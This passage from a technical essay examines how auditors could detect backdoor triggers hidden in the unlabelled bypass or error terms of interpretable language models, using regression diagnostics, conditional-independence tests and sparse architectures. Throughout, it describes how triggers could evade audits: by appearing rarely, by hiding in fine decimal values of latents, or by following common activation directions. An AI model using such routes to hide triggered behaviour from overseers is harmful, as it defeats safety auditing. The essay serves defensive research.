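Ramsey's RESET, short for regression equation specification error test, looks for curvature. The statistician fits a linear regression, squares and cubes its predictions ŷ, and adds them as new inputs:

y = Xβ + γ₂ŷ² + γ₃ŷ³ + noise

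If an F-test shows that γ₂ and γ₃ are not both zero, a straight-line relationship was inadequate. In the example above, the square of the linear fit is enough to recover g exactly, since

g = 2ŷ² − 0.125

An auditor could apply RESET to a regression that predicts some behaviour from the latents. A failure would show that the behaviour is not just a weighted sum of the latents, but not whether the bypass is involved.

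Both tests miss the XOR of two inputs. In the XOR table, every row and every column averages 0.5, so Tukey's row and column effects are all zero, and so are their products. The linear fit is also 0.5 everywhere, so its square and cube are constants and add nothing to the regression. An auditor could find the pattern by adding the product of the two inputs to the regression, but would have to know which two to multiply. With 2,000 inputs, there are about two million pairs.

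### Tests for changing spread

A residual can average zero everywhere but be much larger on some inputs than on others. The Breusch–Pagan test detects this by regressing the squared residuals on the inputs:

r² = δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_k x_k + noise

In a common version, the test statistic is nR², the number of observations times the share of variation that this regression explains. If the spread is constant, nR² should be close to k, the number of inputs. White's test also includes the squares and products of the inputs, so it can detect more complicated changes in spread. For an activation with thousands of entries, an auditor could include products for only a few chosen latents or directions.

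*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports what is essentially a Breusch–Pagan regression, predicting the squared norm of the SAE error from the activation. R² was at least 0.7 on about 97,000 held-out activations. As a rough guide, that puts the test statistic, sample size times R², at about 67,900 or more. If the error's spread were constant, the statistic would be close to the number of activation dimensions, which is under 5,000. The formal test assumes independent observations, and these tokens came from only 300 passages, but the gap is far too large for this to explain, so the size of the SAE error clearly depends on the text.

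That alone is not alarming, because dictionaries have more trouble with some subjects than others. The regression is more useful for deciding where to look. An auditor could sort texts by predicted error and read those with the highest values, or check whether the error is unusually large when users ask for something dangerous.

These tests can detect a rare gate that the linear test misses. If t equals 1 on one token in 100, the residual of g is about ±0.495 when t = 1 and ±0.005 when t = 0. The squared residual is nearly 10,000 times larger when the gate is open. But when t equals 1 half the time, as in the table above, the squared residual is 0.0625 in all four cases, so the spread is constant and neither test detects the gate.

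### Rare inputs with a large influence on the fit

Some observations affect a regression more than others. Leverage measures how unusual an observation's inputs are:

vᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

The matrix X contains the inputs for all observations, and the leverage vᵢ lies between 0 and 1. An observation with leverage near 1 forces the fit to pass almost exactly through it.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined leverage with the size of the residual. The resulting measure, now called Cook's distance, is

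Dᵢ = (sᵢ²/k) × vᵢ/(1 − vᵢ)

where k is the number of coefficients and sᵢ is the residual divided by its standard error. Dᵢ measures how far the estimated coefficients would move without observation i.

An observation can have a small residual and still have a large influence on the estimates. In one of Cook's examples, an observation with sᵢ = 1 and leverage 0.9 has the same distance as one with sᵢ = 5.2 and leverage 0.25. With three coefficients and 27 observations, removing either would move the estimates to the edge of their 95% confidence region. In economic data for 1947 to 1962, Cook found that 1956 had the largest standardised residual but 1951 had the greatest influence.

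Suppose the trigger indicator t equals 1 on exactly one token in the data and the regression includes t as an input. The coefficient of t can then take whatever value fits that token exactly, so the token has leverage 1 and residual 0. An auditor looking for large errors would miss the only triggered example. Cook's distance doesn't help, because its denominator is zero for this token.

Leverage itself still flags the token. If ten tokens contain the trigger, each has a leverage of at least 0.1. With 150,000 tokens and 4,000 coefficients, the average is 4,000/150,000, or about 0.027. The triggered tokens would stand out, but some other tokens probably would too. The triggered tokens would be harder to find if the signal for t shared its direction with common features of the text.

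For a linear skip, Cook's distance could identify the training texts that most influenced W_skip. That would be a sensible check for poisoned data, but it requires the data used to fit the skip. The formula is also exact only for ordinary least squares, so a skip trained together with a sparse part would require an approximation.

### Does the bypass predict behaviour once the auditor knows the latents?

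The tests so far concern structure in the leftovers, most of which may be harmless. An auditor really wants to know whether the bypass predicts a safety-relevant outcome, such as a security flaw in the model's code, beyond what the latents already predict. In statistical terms, the question is whether a bypass value U and an outcome Y are conditionally independent given the latents Z:

U ⊥ Y | Z

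Conditional independence means that U adds no information about Y once Z is known. It fails if the latents cover only a and b while t determines whether the model does harm, but holds if the bypass contains only formatting and the outcome is unrelated to formatting.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a practical test. It has three steps:

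1. Predict U from Z with any suitable regression method, and record the residuals.
2. Predict Y from Z in the same way, and record those residuals.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each observation and check whether the products average zero.

If Rᵢ is the product for observation i, the generalised covariance measure is

T = √n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R)

Under conditional independence, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond about ±2 is evidence against conditional independence. The approximation requires regressions accurate enough that the product of their two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. A poor regression from Z to Y could leave information from the latents in both sets of residuals, producing a large T even when the bypass is conditionally independent of Y given the latents.

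Suppose the model does harm exactly when t = 1, t is unrelated to the latents, and t = 1 on a fraction p of tokens. For small p, T is about √(np), the square root of the expected number of triggered tokens. If one token in 10,000 is triggered and the sample has 100,000 tokens, T is about 3.2. The normal approximation is unreliable with only ten triggered tokens, but the calculation shows that the test needs several of them to detect even a perfect link between bypass and outcome.

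Testing each of a bypass's many directions separately would produce false alarms. With 2,000 directions and the usual 5% threshold, about 100 would look suspicious by chance. To avoid this, Shah and Peters compare the largest absolute value of T over all the pairs with the largest value in simulated data.

The measure can miss effects that cancel on average. Suppose harm is the XOR of t and a latent A that is on half the time. Then t makes harm more likely when A is off and less likely when A is on, so the average product of residuals is zero even though t and A completely determine harm. The auditor can detect the effect by testing t × (1 − 2A) instead of t, since Shah and Peters allow transformations that combine the bypass with the latents. The auditor should choose the transformation in advance or learn it from data not used in the test.

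### Why no test of conditional independence works in general

Shah and Peters also prove that their test's assumptions are unavoidable. If Z is continuous, a test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time under every conditionally independent distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given dependence, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

The proof works by encoding one variable in the distant decimal places of another. Suppose a latent's activation is 0.73, but becomes 0.730000001 whenever t = 1. An auditor who reads the latent to two decimal places sees no change. But t can be computed from the latent's exact value, so the bypass formally adds nothing. These data look almost identical to data in which the bypass is the only source of t, so a test that raises an alarm in that case will also raise a false one here.

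The theorem matters in practice for interpretable models because latents are real numbers and people read them only roughly. A statistical test can fail to distinguish information leaked into a latent's exact strength from information in a separate bypass. An auditor can avoid the theorem by recording only whether each latent is on or off, then testing for dependence within each on–off combination. Any information in a latent's strength would then count as unexplained, which is reasonable if the label describes only whether the concept is present. However, 20 latents have over a million combinations, most of which would contain too few texts to test.

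Unlike most statisticians, auditors can change the bypass and rerun the model, as Debot and Marra do to calculate the Sidechannel Independence Score. A statistical test shows only that the bypass and the outcome vary together, which could happen if the bypass contains a copy of the topic while the model makes its decision elsewhere. The test still helps auditors choose which directions to change, and it is useful when an intervention would push the model into unnatural states.

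### Searching the leftovers with a learned model

Classical tests check for patterns that a statistician specified in advance. Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, describe residual prediction tests, which use a learning algorithm to find the patterns. The statistician fits a linear model, trains a second method to predict its residuals, and measures how accurate the predictions are. If the linear model is right, the residuals contain only noise and the second method should predict them poorly.

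Even pure noise is somewhat predictable on the data used for training, so the result needs a baseline. Shah and Bühlmann show that, when noise is normally distributed and ordinary least squares applies, the scaled residuals of a correct model don't depend on its unknown coefficients or noise level. The statistician can therefore simulate B sets of residuals from random numbers and run the same procedure on each. The p-value is

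(1 + number of simulated sets predicted at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

When none of 999 simulations is as predictable as the real residuals, the p-value is 0.001. The usual F-test for adding a group of variables is a special case in which the second method is also linear.

A better-chosen second method can find patterns that the F-test misses. Shah and Bühlmann applied both to data on 442 diabetes patients to test whether a linear model with ten predictors had missed squared terms and interactions. The F-test gave a p-value of about 10%. The second method, which was designed for cases where only a few of these terms matter and combined results over 100 settings, gave a p-value below 1%.

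An auditor could predict the model's tendency to refuse from its latents, then train a random forest to predict the residuals from the bypass. Ordinary least squares is unusable when there are more latents than texts, as there often are. For that case, Shah and Bühlmann offer a version based on the Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, but this version needs stronger assumptions to be calibrated.

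A successful prediction would not prove that the bypass holds extra information, because the latents might affect refusal nonlinearly and the bypass might contain the same nonlinear combinations of latents. The auditor should compare two flexible learners, one given only the latents and one also given the bypass, and measure how much adding the bypass improves prediction.

Any flexible learner can also memorise its training data. *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* (2025) deals with this by training the learner on one part of the data and testing on another. Its setting is economics, but the test would be useful here because its false-alarm guarantee holds even if the learner doesn't find the true pattern, and it can detect a problem as long as the learner picks up some of the signal. For language models, the auditor should keep all tokens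 from one document in the same part, or the learner could succeed by recognising the document.

Research on fairness has produced a closely related method. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, audit classifiers that are accurate overall but fail on particular groups of people. A predictor f is multiaccurate with respect to a class C of test functions if every function c in the class satisfies

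E[c(x) × (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α

Here y(x) is the correct answer and α is a small tolerance. If c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for others, the condition limits how much the predictor overestimates for that group, weighted by the group's size. Including −c in the class limits underestimates too. The audit trains a learner to find a function that correlates with the mistakes f − y. If the correlation on new data exceeds α, the predictor fails the audit.

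To audit a bypass, an auditor could use f to forecast from the latents whether the model will produce harmful code, and let y record whether it did. The learner would search for functions of the bypass and latents that identify wrong forecasts. A decision tree could represent the XOR of t and A with two successive splits, but the first split might be hard to find because neither t nor A is informative alone. The auditor could then read the texts on which the latents gave the most misleading forecasts.

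Kim and colleagues tried multiaccuracy audits with simple linear learners and decision trees. For a classifier that guessed gender from photographs, the audit worked better on a representation from a separately trained autoencoder than on the classifier's own internal representation. An audit of a bypass might likewise work better if the learner used a representation of each text that doesn't come from the audited model. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) notes that multiaccuracy audits were mainly meant to improve predictors and that accurate detection was not necessarily a goal, so they might need changes before anyone relies on them to find backdoors.

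The protection also weakens for rare groups. Kim and colleagues prove that a multiaccurate predictor's error rate on a group S is at most

2(α + τ)/γ

where γ is the group's share of the data and τ measures how closely some function in C matches the correct answers on that group. If α and τ are both 0.001, the limit is 4% for a group that makes up a tenth of the data. For a group that makes up one part in 10,000, the formula gives 40, or 4,000%, which is no limit at all.

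### Triggers that never appear in the audit

Even a perfect detector needs something to detect. Suppose an auditor checks n independent samples and never sees the harmful behaviour. If its true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

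If 1,000,000 samples contain no harmful cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million requests a day could misbehave about 300 times a day. If the detector catches only half of the harmful cases, the upper limit on the rate doubles to about 6 in a million.

The samples must also be independent. One million tokens might come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the trigger is a property of the whole document, such as its author or date, the auditor has only 1,000 independent samples, and the limit is about 3 in 1,000.

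The calculation assumes that requests in deployment resemble the audit data, so it fails completely against a secret trigger. The attacker decides when to use the trigger, so it may never appear in the audit data, however much the auditor collects.

Auditors can still watch for unusual activations after deployment. A secret trigger may push the bypass in a direction that barely varied during the audit. The new input's leverage, calculated from the audit data, would then be very high. This check doesn't require triggered examples or knowledge of the outcome. It would also flag harmless novelties such as a rare language, and an attacker could evade it by sending the signal along directions in which the bypass often varies on ordinary text.

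### Choosing a diagnostic

Each test misses different things, so an auditor would need several. Three have published results on trained language models: the regression of SAE error on the activation, Dorrell's condition, and a Breusch–Pagan-type regression. The other uses in the table are proposals. Except for monitoring after release, all the tests need triggered examples in the data to find a backdoor.

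| Diagnostic | What it would catch | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual plots | Trends and changing spread in the chosen views | Patterns that depend on several variables together | Latents and bypass values |
| Linear regression of the leftover on the activation | Directions that an SAE fails to represent | All nonlinear patterns; passes automatically after a least-squares skip on the same data | Activations and the error |
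| Dorrell's condition | Missing concepts that occur only alongside an existing latent; unsuitable text | Concepts unrelated to the latents | Activations, the SAE and its λ |
| Tukey's test | A bypass that strengthens or blocks the effect of the latents | XOR and other interactions without separate row and column effects | Ability to exchange latents and bypass values between runs |
| RESET | Curved effects, and interactions that follow the linear prediction | XOR; whether the bypass is responsible | Latents and measured behaviour |
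| Breusch–Pagan and White tests | Types of text on which the leftover is unusually large | Patterns with constant spread | Activations and the leftover |
| Leverage and Cook's distance | Rare inputs and training texts with a strong influence on the skip | Signals along common directions | Activations; for Cook's distance, the data used to fit the skip |
| Generalised covariance measure | Information about behaviour that the latents lack | Effects that cancel on average | Latents, bypass values and measured behaviour |
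| Residual prediction test | Any pattern that the chosen learner can find | Patterns too rare or complex for the learner | The same, with separate data for testing |
| Multiaccuracy audit | Groups of inputs on which the latents give wrong forecasts | Very small groups | The same, with separate data for testing |
| Leverage monitoring after release | New inputs that push the bypass in unfamiliar directions | Triggers that use familiar directions | Bypass values while the model runs |

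## What happens when designers shrink, isolate or remove the bypass

No diagnostic can find a trigger that never appears in the audit data, so it may be better to have less of the bypass to search. Designers can remove the bypass from the architecture, penalise the model for relying on it, or isolate the readable part so that the bypass can't displace it. These remedies require more compute or reduce accuracy, and each published design still has at least one unlabelled path.

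### Removing Steerling's error term

Madsen and colleagues removed the error term from small trial versions of Steerling, so the model had to predict every token from its known and unknown concepts alone. This caused a lasting increase in the model's loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage from four options, it scored about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version that kept the error term. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

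Even this version was not fully readable, because the unknown concepts still carried unlabelled information and the transformer layers that compute the concepts were still dense. Keeping the error term reduced performance much less. Steerling-8B, which kept it, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

### Removing most of the weights

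Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and kept most of their weights at zero by zeroing all but the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from or write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

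They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check all of them. A circuit for counting nested brackets is harder to follow because its six main channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description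 add another 1,217.

The bracket circuit led to a correct prediction about the full model. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should weaken the signal. The full model failed on long nested lists, and similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. Predictions like this are valuable to an auditor because they concern the model people would use.

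One dense component remains in these models, a table B with an entry for every pair of tokens. The model adds the row for the latest token to its output scores:

scores = sparse network's scores + B[latest token]

The table means the sparse network doesn't have to store which tokens often follow each other. It is a dense bypass, but an auditor can read it because its effect depends on a single token. With a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, the table would have four million entries, but an auditor could find every token that promotes one dangerous output by sorting a single column of 2,000. The linear skip of a skip transcoder cannot be read this simply, because its input is a whole activation computed by earlier layers.

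The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, by Gao and colleagues' estimate. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. But each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it would have its own reconstruction error, and an auditor of the dense model would again have to ask what that error contains.

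### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit helps an auditor only if the full model uses it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that such models have smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested they did not describe what the full models were doing.

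One test of pruning used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a new mechanism from the model's parts instead of uncovering an existing one.

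Some parts of the model also changed function after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation on the last token did not predict whether the sentence was a question. In another, an attention head that normally attends to a person's name earlier in the text attended equally to every token. The pruned circuit still worked because the only information left to copy came from the name.

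The most worrying result for an auditor is that circuits that work well on the data used for pruning can fail on new inputs. Given "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should continue with "him". It could match the first person's gender or choose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Both rules work when the two people have different genders, as they always did in the pruning data. When they had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts. Of the 77 circuits that worked well on the pruning data, many gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in the same-gender cases.

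In those cases, pruning had deleted the mechanism that mattered. The deleted parts pose the same problem as an error term, because they affect behaviour but do not appear in the explanation.

Drori blames these results on the pruning method, so they don't show that weight-sparse training fails. He used a harsher version of the method, which sets deleted parts to zero instead of to their averages. He thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which parts outside the circuit to remove. This would expose circuits that work only because the effects of the deleted parts happen to cancel.

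Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time, without pruning. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovers little.

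| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, a dense model | 0.4% |

Weight sparsity helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have roles that the rules could not express, because most rules covered only one or two neighbouring tokens. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

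Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also describe Drori's design as a sparse core with a dense output head, and say it performs better for its size than a fully sparse model. Drori's post describes only separate sparse and dense models, with no such head. A hybrid would take less compute to train, but its head would be another dense path. How much computation the head could hide would depend on whether it reads a single token, as the table B does, or the core's entire final activation.

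Removing weights after training does not necessarily give the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its circuits larger. In one model, removing the smallest 70% of the weights raised the circuits' share of the network's nodes by 3.75 percentage points. This was a different kind of network and far less sparse than the Python models, but the result suggests that small circuits come from training under a sparsity constraint, and that the number of zero weights is a poor measure of how readable a model is.

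### Sparse MLPs with ordinary attention

It is cheaper to restrict only the MLPs. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put a sparse bottleneck before every MLP in a design called the ParityTransformer. Writing B for the bottleneck, each layer computes

x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(B(x_mid))

B rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. A formula generates each direction from its index, so the computer doesn't have to store the dictionary. Unlike an SAE user, the designers do not add an error term back, so the MLP receives only the sparse version.

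Mack and colleagues conclude that no hidden channel can influence the MLPs. This improves on an SAE with its error restored, but it doesn't cover the whole model. The attention heads read the dense residual stream directly, and x_mid also reaches the next layer without passing through B. An attention head could read an unlabelled signal and write its result straight into the final output.

Attention can also implement conditional logic without an MLP. In the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, one attention head averages the evidence for open brackets and another applies the threshold that separates nested lists from flat ones. An attention head in a ParityTransformer could therefore replace the later unit that opened when t = 1 in the gating example. Mack and colleagues tried putting the bottleneck before attention as well, but left attention dense because the features were harder to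 interpret and the loss was similar.

A smaller gap could arise because the bottleneck rescales its output to match the length of its input. Unless an earlier step has already fixed that length, it gives the MLP an unlabeled number computed from the whole dense activation, and one number can be enough to carry an override.

To match a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many training tokens and 1.22 times as long per token, or about 8 times the total training time. To match one with about 200 million parameters, it needed 9.4 times as many tokens and 1.47 times as long per token, or about 14 times the training time. Changing the ParityTransformer's answer took fewer feature edits than with SAEs on all three circuits tested. However, descriptions of its features were less accurate, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two types of SAE.

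Mack and colleagues also planted a small behaviour in the 200-million-parameter version by fine-tuning it on text in which "confidential" followed "deploy". They then used the model's sparse features to search for the 100 poisoned documents among 12,800 clean ones. Queries containing the trigger retrieved more poisoned documents than ordinary queries did, and the features worked about as well as those of an SAE. Most of the retrieved documents were still clean, and the search started from a known example of the behaviour. The experiment did not test whether the behaviour ran through the sparse MLPs or the dense attention heads.

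*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts what each MLP writes instead of what it reads. Each MLP in its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute to a given token. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, with no error term. A language model given written descriptions of the neurons could predict which texts would activate them with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

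At most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce 14 of 15 additional predictions almost fully, and the median was 12. But these counts include only MLP neurons. The test switched off the other MLP neurons and left every attention head running, so the heads could contribute any amount without increasing the count. The model was also trained only on short children's stories, so these results are weak evidence about larger systems.

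Researchers can use a model with known sparse units to check the tools they fit to dense models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one layer of such a model, giving it as many latents as the layer had neurons. The transcoder left only 1% of the output's variation unexplained, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of just 0.71 with the closest true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. An SAE left 3.8% unexplained and had an average similarity of 0.47. A tool can therefore have a very small reconstruction error and still learn many wrong latents, even when a perfect answer exists.

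| Design | What is sparse | Measured cost | Unlabelled paths that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling without its error term | The final step | HellaSwag score of 0.31 instead of 0.36 | Unknown concepts; all earlier layers |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Nearly all weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Weights that nobody has described |
| ParityTransformer | The input to each MLP | 8 to 14 times the training cost | Attention and the residual stream |
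| Sparse Transformer | The active neurons in each MLP | MLPs eight times wider for the same loss | Attention and the residual stream |

### Penalising use of the side channel

Developers of concept models can keep the side channel but train the model to need it less. Debot and Marra add a penalty based on their independence score. For each training example with input x, concepts c and answer y, the model maximises

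log p(y | c, x) + α log p(c | x) − β × D

The left-hand term rewards correct answers and the middle term rewards correct concepts. D is the distance between the model's predictions when the side channel works normally and its predictions when the channel's value is cut off from the input. Increasing β penalizes this distance more heavily. Debot and Marra report that this made models rely much less on their side channels and made it easier for users to change an answer by correcting a concept.

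The cost in accuracy depends on how much the concepts can do alone. The side channel can turn a wrong answer into a right one only on inputs where it changes the answer, so

accuracy ≤ accuracy without the side channel + (1 − SIS)

If the concepts alone give 80% accuracy and the developer wants 95%, the independence score cannot exceed 85%. A more flexible predictor can avoid this trade-off when the concepts are sufficient, as in the digit-addition task, but its final step may be harder to follow.

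A simple calculation shows what the penalty would do to a poisoned example. Suppose there are two possible answers and the concepts give the attacker's false label a probability q of 1%. Let D be the difference between the probabilities in the two modes. If the side channel can recognise this example and set the label's probability p freely, training chooses p to maximise

ln p − β|p − q|

For β between 1 and 100, the best choice is p = 1/β, so the side channel changes the answer only if β is below 2. The rarity of the example doesn't matter, because rarity reduces the reward and the penalty equally.

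The same calculation applies to a correctly labeled example whose concepts point to the wrong answer. A β large enough to block every poisoned label would also block every useful correction, since the penalty measures only how far the side channel moves the answer. The penalty also acts only on the training data, so it would not affect an attacker who edits the side channel after training. Barbiero and colleagues note that an interpretability constraint in the training objective encourages the desired property locally but doesn't guarantee it, whereas a constraint built into the architecture guarantees it even on unfamiliar inputs.

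### Isolating the readable part

A side channel that learns quickly can cause the model to make little use of its concepts, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises apples by texture. *The Standard Interpretable Model* proposes two requirements to prevent this. Isolation shields the interpretable part from the side channel, and consistency preserves that part's interpretable properties in the combined model.

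A simple way to isolate the concepts is to train them first. Suppose a model predicts "apple" from aR + bT, where R is the concept of roundness and T is texture, which comes through the side channel. If R and T always agree in the training data, any a and b that add up to 1 fit it perfectly, so joint training may end with a = 0 and b = 1. If the developer fits a alone first, it becomes 1. The developer can then freeze a and train the side channel on the remaining error, which leaves b at 0 because there is no error left to fit.

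Isolating the side channel prevents it from taking over work that the concepts can do, but doesn't stop a backdoor. If poisoned examples change the answer whenever a trigger t is present, the side channel will learn the effect of t because the concepts don't account for it. Isolation could still help an auditor, because the side channel would contain less ordinary computation to search through.

Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque models without compromising on interpretability, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. But one of their premises is that inputs with identical concepts should receive the same output. A side channel that adds anything the concepts lack can give such inputs different outputs. The isolated part may still satisfy the premise, but the combined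 model, which is the one that matters for safety, does not.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses a related problem with user corrections. If a user changes "wings" from absent to present, an ordinary side channel still reflects the original input and may override the correction. The paper's side channel updates after related corrections, which should reduce such conflicts. But a correction would not cause it to remove a trigger signal that is unrelated to every concept.

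### The dispute over leakage

Closing a side channel doesn't necessarily remove the information it carried. Most concept models use soft concept values, such as 0.93 for "wings", whose exact size can carry extra information.

Suppose an answer depends entirely on a hidden signal t, which is 1 half the time, and the model has no side channel. On images that do show wings, it could give "wings" a value of 0.95 when t = 1 and 0.90 when t = 0. Both values correctly indicate wings. A linear predictor can then recover t from the score

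200 × (wings − 0.925)

which is 5 when t = 1 and −5 when t = 0. The predictor is now over 99% confident of the correct answer each time. In the usual logarithmic loss, the answer improves from 0.69 to 0.007 per image, while lowering "wings" from 0.95 to 0.90 costs only 0.05. Training for accuracy will favour this exchange unless the developer gives the concept labels a very large weight.

Trained language models also use the size and sign of their activations in this way even when no attacker is involved. In the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, the size of one channel's activation represents how deeply a list is nested. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they had to treat the two signs as separate features.

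Critics argue that leakage undermines both explanation and correction. Barbiero and colleagues require a concept to mean the same thing to the model as to the user. A concept fails this test if its exact value also encodes something else. Correcting such a concept can have unintended effects. If a user sets "wings" to exactly 1 in the example above, the score becomes 15 whatever t was, because the model loses the information it needs. Debot and Marra likewise treat a strict bottleneck as interpretable only on the assumption that its developers have prevented leakage.

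Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote *The Standard Interpretable Model*, answers that leakage can be both benign and necessary. The earlier animal classifier without "scales" might give "four legs" a slightly lower value for lizards than for mammals. This would help it identify reptiles, and few people would object.

The two sides agree about the mechanism and differ mainly about what a concept model is for. Someone who wants an accurate model that responds well to corrections can accept the lizard example. But the same small difference could also encode a hospital's mark on an X-ray or an attacker's trigger, and an auditor cannot tell which from the value alone. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence does not resolve the worry about such shortcuts.

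Developers can block this route by rounding every concept to 0 or 1. Twenty rounded concepts can carry at most 20 bits of information, while twenty values with two decimal places can carry about 133. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about the concepts, so it is likely to reduce accuracy. The model could still encode t by giving some concepts the wrong value, but an auditor with correct labels could detect those errors. An auditor can also test an unchanged model by rounding its concept values and counting how many answers change, much as the independence score counts changes when the side channel is cut off.

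### Translating dense activity into text

If removing the bypass is impractical, auditors may still be able to read it. One approach is to train a tool to describe a model's activations in words, without first breaking them into sparse latents. In principle, the tool could describe a reconstruction error or the output of a linear skip as easily as any other activation.

A fluent description can be wrong or leave out the part that matters. We could check it by having a second tool rebuild the activation from the text and measuring the difference, but this has the same weakness as variance unexplained. A description that left out the rare signal t from the earlier example would still allow an almost perfect reconstruction.

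A better test would use models with a known signal planted in the bypass. Researchers could have the translator describe the bypass with the signal on and off, without any hint of what to look for, and count how often the descriptions reveal the difference. Some of the signals should be absent from the translator's training data, because a secret trigger would be absent from it too.
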